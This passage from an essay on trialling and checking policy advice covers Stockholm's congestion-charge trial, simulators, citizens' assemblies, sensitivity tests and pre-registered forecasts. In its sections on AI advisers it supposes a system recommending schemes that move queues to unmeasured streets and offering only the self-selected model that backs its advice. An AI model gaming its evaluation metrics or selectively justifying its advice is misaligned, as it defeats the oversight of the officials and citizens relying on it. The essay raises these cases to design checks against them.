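The decision to hold the trial was less democratic than the referendum that followed it. Eliasson (2014) recounts in *The Stockholm congestion charges* that the city's Social Democratic mayor promised before the 2002 election that there would be no road tolls in the next term. Her party then needed the Greens' support to form a national government, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial in return. Opponents called for a referendum, which they were confident of winning. Politicians scheduled it for September 2006, after the trial, and Eliasson thinks this timing was crucial.

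On weekdays, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor (about €1 to €2) each time they crossed the boundary, depending on the hour. Traffic across it fell on the first day, and queuing times soon dropped by 30 to 50 per cent. The table shows traffic compared with 2005 levels and support for the charges among people who had an opinion.

| Date | Charges | Traffic compared with 2005 | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
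| Spring 2004 | Planned | – | 43% |
| Autumn 2005 | About to start | – | 34% |
| Spring 2006 | Trial | 21% lower | 53% |
| September 2006 | Off | 5–10% lower | 53% (referendum) |
| December 2007 | Permanent | 19% lower | 65% |
| 2011 | Permanent | 21% lower | 68% |
| 2013 | Permanent | 22% lower | 72% |

Traffic fell when the charges began, rose when they stopped and fell again when they returned in August 2007. A single fall might have had another cause, such as a rise in fuel prices, but it is hard to think of one that would have started and stopped on the same dates.

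The transport model had forecast a 16 per cent fall in traffic over the charged hours, and the comparable measured fall was 20 per cent. Several experts and the modellers themselves had considered the forecast unrealistically large. The official target was only 10 to 15 per cent, a figure loosely based on earlier proposals for road charges. Drivers were even less accurate about their own behaviour. Their survey answers before and during the trial implied that they would cut or had cut their trips by 5 to 10 per cent, while private trips fell by about 30 per cent.

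These results support Forrester's opinion that a model can predict a system better than the people in it. But this model used data on how people actually travelled, which critics said *Urban Dynamics* lacked. It also could not represent queues that spread back from a bottleneck, so its forecasts of travel times outside the boundary were completely wrong.

### Why opinion changed

In *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (2014), Eliasson compared six surveys and found that support for the charges had risen even among people who thought the charges had no effect on congestion. By 2011 belief in the benefits had fallen back to about its 2004 level, but support had not. Among the drivers who paid most often, support had risen from 15 to 53 per cent. Eliasson therefore doubted the natural explanation, that people came to support the charges because they saw them work. He, Hultkrantz and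 colleagues had taken that view in *The Stockholm congestion charging trial 2006* (2009), calling the visible improvement in travel times "pivotal".

He suggests several other causes. The problems people had feared, such as crowded trains, mostly did not appear. The new centre-right government spent the revenue on a bypass, so drivers could no longer see the charges as an attack on them. People also tend to prefer whatever arrangement they already have (status quo bias). *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2016) reports surveys of Gothenburg residents before and after the city introduced charges in 2013. It concludes that status quo bias was the main cause there and that larger-than-expected benefits explained none of the change.

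If so, growing approval is weak evidence that a policy is good, because people would get used to a bad one too. Suppose support rises after 90 per cent of good policies and 70 per cent of bad ones, and 30 per cent of surprising proposals are good. A rise in support then increases the chance that a policy is good only from 30 to 36 per cent. The traffic counts are much better evidence. Stockholm also reduced the problem by switching the charges off before the vote. Residents had recently lived both with and without the charges, and a yes vote meant bringing them back.

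Gothenburg shows why the order matters. Its congestion charges began without a trial, and in September 2014, 57 per cent of voters opposed them in an advisory referendum. The council kept them because it had already committed the revenue to road and rail projects. In Stockholm, all the parties had promised to follow the result of the city's own referendum.

New York introduced its toll in January 2025. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, found that it raised speeds in the toll zone by 11 per cent, with little effect on air quality or consumer spending. In December 2024, statewide support was 29 per cent and opposition 51 per cent in a Siena poll reported by the Partnership for New York City. By May 2025, support was 39 per cent and opposition 41 per cent, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025). Opinion moved the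 same way as in Stockholm, but New York held no referendum on the toll.

Even Stockholm's vote left some people out. Suburban drivers paid the congestion charge, but the parties had promised to follow the city's result. Some surrounding municipalities held their own votes, which had no legal influence, and a majority of all the ballots combined opposed the charges. Eliasson points out that only municipalities where polls showed opposition held these votes, so the combined total is no fairer a measure. A city that wants its citizens to keep the decision has to settle beforehand whose votes will count.

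### Which policies a trial suits

Congestion charges suited a short trial because they worked within days, the city could undo them as quickly, and cameras and traffic counters could measure the main effect. Similarly, the players in *Democratic AI* could vote sensibly on a rule because they had tried both it and its rival within half an hour.

Forrester's housing policy fails on all these counts. A city cannot put back a demolished house, and employers may take years to build on the cleared land. They would probably not build at all if the city might reverse the policy in seven months. Stockholm faced a mild form of this problem, since some people doubted drivers would change their habits for a temporary charge. And if Forrester was right that good policies often do harm first, a short trial would lead citizens to reject good policies and approve remedies that help briefly and then fail.

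For such policies, a city can sometimes test one step in the argument. It could clear a few vacant plots, offer them to employers for ten years and count the jobs. Nobody would lose a home, and the test would show whether land is what employers lack, but not whether poor families leave when housing becomes scarce.

Trials work just as well when the advice comes from an AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow, because a traffic counter gives the same reading whoever proposed the policy. Stockholm's trial showed that the planners had trusted their own model too little. But the system should not also choose what to measure. If it can predict that the city will judge a scheme by traffic on three bridges, it might recommend one that moves the queues to another street. Stockholm commissioned almost 30 reports on its trial, covering shops, air quality, buses and taxis as well as traffic, so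 a harm of that kind would have been hard to miss.

### Citizens who work the model themselves

A trial lets people judge a policy without understanding the argument for it. In participatory system dynamics, the people affected try to understand the argument by helping to build a model or running it themselves, as the residents of Concord did with Forrester's method.

Krystyna Stave (2003) used a small model at public meetings on water shortages in Las Vegas, where residents could suggest remedies and see the simulated results. Surprisingly, saving water indoors hardly helped, because the city treats its wastewater and returns it to Lake Mead, and may then take out the same amount again. A household that uses 200 litres a day indoors and 200 on its garden therefore reduces the lake by only about 200. Cutting garden use by 50 litres leaves 50 more in the lake, while the same cut indoors leaves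 almost no more. Anyone who understands where the water goes can check this claim without the model.

Evidence on how well such projects work is thin. Etiënne Rouwette and colleagues (2002) reviewed 107 projects in which groups built models together. Most reports were positive, but many had no comparison group, and the people who ran the projects often wrote the reports.

En-ROADS, a free climate simulator from Climate Interactive and MIT, reaches far more people. Users move sliders for policies such as a carbon price or tree planting and immediately see the projected temperature in 2100. Planting trees lowers it less than many users expect, because trees need a lot of land and take decades to grow. Users can also read the equations and change some of the assumptions, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

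The largest evaluation is of World Climate, a role-play that uses a sister model, C-ROADS. Participants act as national delegations, negotiate emissions cuts, and run the model to see what their agreement would achieve. Juliette Rooney-Varga, John Sterman and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,042 participants in eight countries before and after the exercise. They reported gains in knowledge, sense of urgency and intention to act, and 81 per cent became more motivated to combat climate change. The gains were as strong among Americans who opposed government regulation as among others.

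The study had no control group, and the second survey came soon after the game, when the effects of persuasion are strongest. Participants who felt more urgency also became more willing to act, but those who had learned more did not. A vivid game built on a wrong model might produce the same enthusiasm. A stricter evaluation would test whether users notice an error planted in some copies of the simulator.

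### Sterman and Starr

Sterman, who developed Forrester's method further, has the best evidence that people need such tools. He and Linda Booth Sweeney asked 212 MIT graduate students to sketch the path of emissions that would stop carbon dioxide from building up in the air. The gas builds up as long as emissions exceed removals, just as the water in a bathtub rises as long as more flows in than drains out. If people emit 40 billion tonnes a year and nature removes 20 billion, keeping emissions steady adds 20 billion tonnes every year. Yet 84 per cent of the students drew paths that broke this rule. This supports Forrester's claim about intuition better than his own examples did, because people can see the error without trusting a model.

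In *Learning in and about Complex Systems* (1994), Sterman argued that people learn little from real systems because the results come late and have many causes. In a simulation they can try a policy, see decades of results in minutes and try again. He warned of a "video game syndrome", in which people play too much and think too little. He wanted them to state what they expected before each run and then explain why they were wrong.

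The same year, the sociologist Paul Starr described the opposite danger in The American Prospect. While playing the city-building game SimCity, he complained to his eleven-year-old daughter that it was biased against districts that mix homes and shops. "It's just the way the game works," she told him. A few months earlier, while he was working on President Bill Clinton's health plan, a White House colleague had given him similar advice about an assumption in the model used by the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed laws will cost. The colleague thought it was hopeless to ask the office to change the assumption, so policy would have to adjust to it.

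Starr concluded that policymakers who rely on simulations give up power to the people who define the models. He thought the director of the Congressional Budget Office might be as powerful as any member of Congress, despite having no vote there. Will Wright, who designed SimCity, had read Forrester, so Starr's daughter was learning about cities partly from a game influenced by *Urban Dynamics*.

Starr thought SimCity taught children to manage complicated systems, and he did not want to abolish simulations. He worried more about SimHealth, a health policy game, because it claimed to show the effects of real proposals. Players could change some of its assumptions but not its basic structure.

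Sterman might well have agreed. In the 2002 lecture *All Models Are Wrong* he said that the most important assumptions of a model are the ones its authors left out. Users cannot find these by moving sliders. Someone could have tried every demolition rate in Forrester's urban model without learning that it had no suburbs. People who build even a crude model have to decide what to include, so they are more likely to ask what is missing from somebody else's. Most citizens do not have time to build one, so they would depend on a critic who had.

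An AI adviser is much harder to inspect than SimHealth, because nobody can read its billions of internal numbers as a list of assumptions. But a city can require the system to justify its advice with a small model that anyone can run, much as researchers at DeepMind replaced an unexplained rule for sharing money with a one-line formula. Citizens can then dispute the model, whatever produced it. The system could still write many small models and offer the one that supports its advice, so critics have to build others and see whether they give the same answer.

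### Assemblies that question experts

A citizens' assembly gives a small group of people, usually chosen at random, the time to study a question and hear from experts. Ireland's assembly met over five weekends in 2016 and 2017 to discuss abortion, which the constitution then almost entirely banned. Its 99 members heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, and 64 per cent voted to allow abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. Many politicians thought this went further than the public would accept, but in 2018, 66 per cent of voters chose to repeal the ban.

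Electricity companies in Texas held similar events in the late 1990s, bringing random samples of customers together for a weekend with experts who disagreed. The share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. Both cases show that people will change their minds, or reach conclusions that surprise politicians, after hearing the evidence. But the questions were mainly about values, so neither case shows that an assembly can tell whether a surprising forecast is correct.

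Cristina Lafont objects to giving citizens' assemblies the final decision for the same reason she objects to blind deference to experts. The other citizens would have to obey 99 people whose discussions they had not heard. She accepts assemblies that try to convince the rest of the public. Ireland's assembly met this condition because it advised parliament and left the decision to voters.

An assembly that questioned an AI system directly would be in a weak position, because the system could win members over by the sheer number of its claims. Members could instead ask for its few most important claims in writing and have human specialists report on each one. Members would still be well placed to decide whether quieter streets are worth a longer journey.

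### Published assumptions

In a 2020 manifesto in *Nature*, Andrea Saltelli and colleagues asked modellers to state their assumptions, admit what they don't know and claim no more certainty than their models support. They also want modellers to test how the result changes when all the uncertain assumptions vary together, because changing one at a time can miss a failure. In the Mill Bridge example, 42,000 cars cross the river, the planner expects 4,000 drivers to give up the trip, and queues form if either remaining bridge carries more than 20,000 cars. If slightly fewer drivers give up the trip and the rest split slightly unevenly between the bridges, queues could form even though neither change alone would cause them.

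| Drivers who give up the trip | Cars on each bridge | If queues form at 20,000 | If queues form at 19,200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 19,000 | No queues | No queues |
| 2,500 | 19,750 | No queues | Queues |

The plan survives either mistake alone, but not both.

Publication allows outsiders to run such tests. In March 2020 the British government relied partly on CovidSim, an epidemic model from Imperial College London, when it decided on a lockdown. The team later published the code, and Wouter Edeling and colleagues (2021) tested the model. They found that its results depended mostly on 19 of its 940 settings, and that uncertainty about these could grow by up to 300 per cent in the output. These findings came a year after the decision, so a government that wants to use such tests has to fund them before it needs the advice.

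Publishing every number inside an AI system might not help anyone understand its advice, but an official can run a sensitivity test just by asking questions. The official could tell the system to assume that 4,000 drivers will give up the trip, then 2,000, then none, and ask each time whether to close Mill Bridge. If no drivers gave up the trip, each remaining bridge would carry 21,000 cars. If the system still recommends closure to shorten journeys in that case, its advice does not depend on the reason it gave. If its answer changes at the right point, the test shows only that the system is consistent, and the city still has to find out how many drivers will give up the trip.

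### Rival advisers

Starr's remedy was to have many black boxes, to discourage faith in any one, and to open them up. Epidemic forecasting offers some support for having many. During the Covid-19 pandemic, dozens of American teams sent weekly forecasts of deaths to a shared collection, and Estee Cramer and colleagues (2022) found that a combined forecast was more consistently accurate than any single team's. Congress, however, wanted one official estimate of costs, because its budget rules would not bind anyone who could choose between several.

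Rival experts help only if they can examine the same material, which the US housing department's committee could not do with Forrester's model. A city should therefore give a critic the data, computer time and a fee that doesn't depend on whether the critic finds a fault.

Since AI systems share many errors, a debate between two of them is not enough. At least one rival should be a person or a simple method with different weaknesses. In Stockholm, a useful rival would have been someone who doubted the transport model and counted queues by hand.

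### Expiry dates and recorded predictions

Stockholm's trial charges ended automatically on 31 July 2006, and bringing them back took a new decision. The automatic end matters because of status quo bias. If a policy lasts until somebody repeals it, the people it harms have to persuade everyone who has grown used to it.

An expiry date means a policy can't continue without a new vote, but legislators may not review it carefully before they vote. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Some may have deserved to become permanent, but outsiders could hardly judge because much of the evidence was secret. Stockholm's voters, by contrast, could judge the congestion charges from published measurements and several weeks without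 them.

Expiry dates work even if nobody understands the adviser, provided that someone other than the adviser assesses the results. A city could also set them for its use of the adviser. For one month a year, its planners could work without the AI system and compare their proposals with what it would have proposed. The planners would keep some of their skills, and the council would learn whether it could still govern without the system.

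Recorded predictions stop an adviser from deciding afterwards what counts as success. There is some evidence from medicine that this matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments to prevent or treat heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a benefit. After researchers had to register their main measure of success in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Later trials may have compared new treatments with better existing ones, but the size of the drop suggests some earlier researchers had chosen their measure after seeing the results.

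AI systems make it easier to check surprising advice, because an official can ask for a dated forecast with every recommendation. The official has to save all the forecasts, including those for policies the city rejected, or the system's supporters could later publish only its successes. Before Stockholm introduced its congestion charge, the modellers wrote down a forecast that they thought was too high. Keeping it let them see later that the model had been right about the number of cars and wrong about the queues outside the charging zone.
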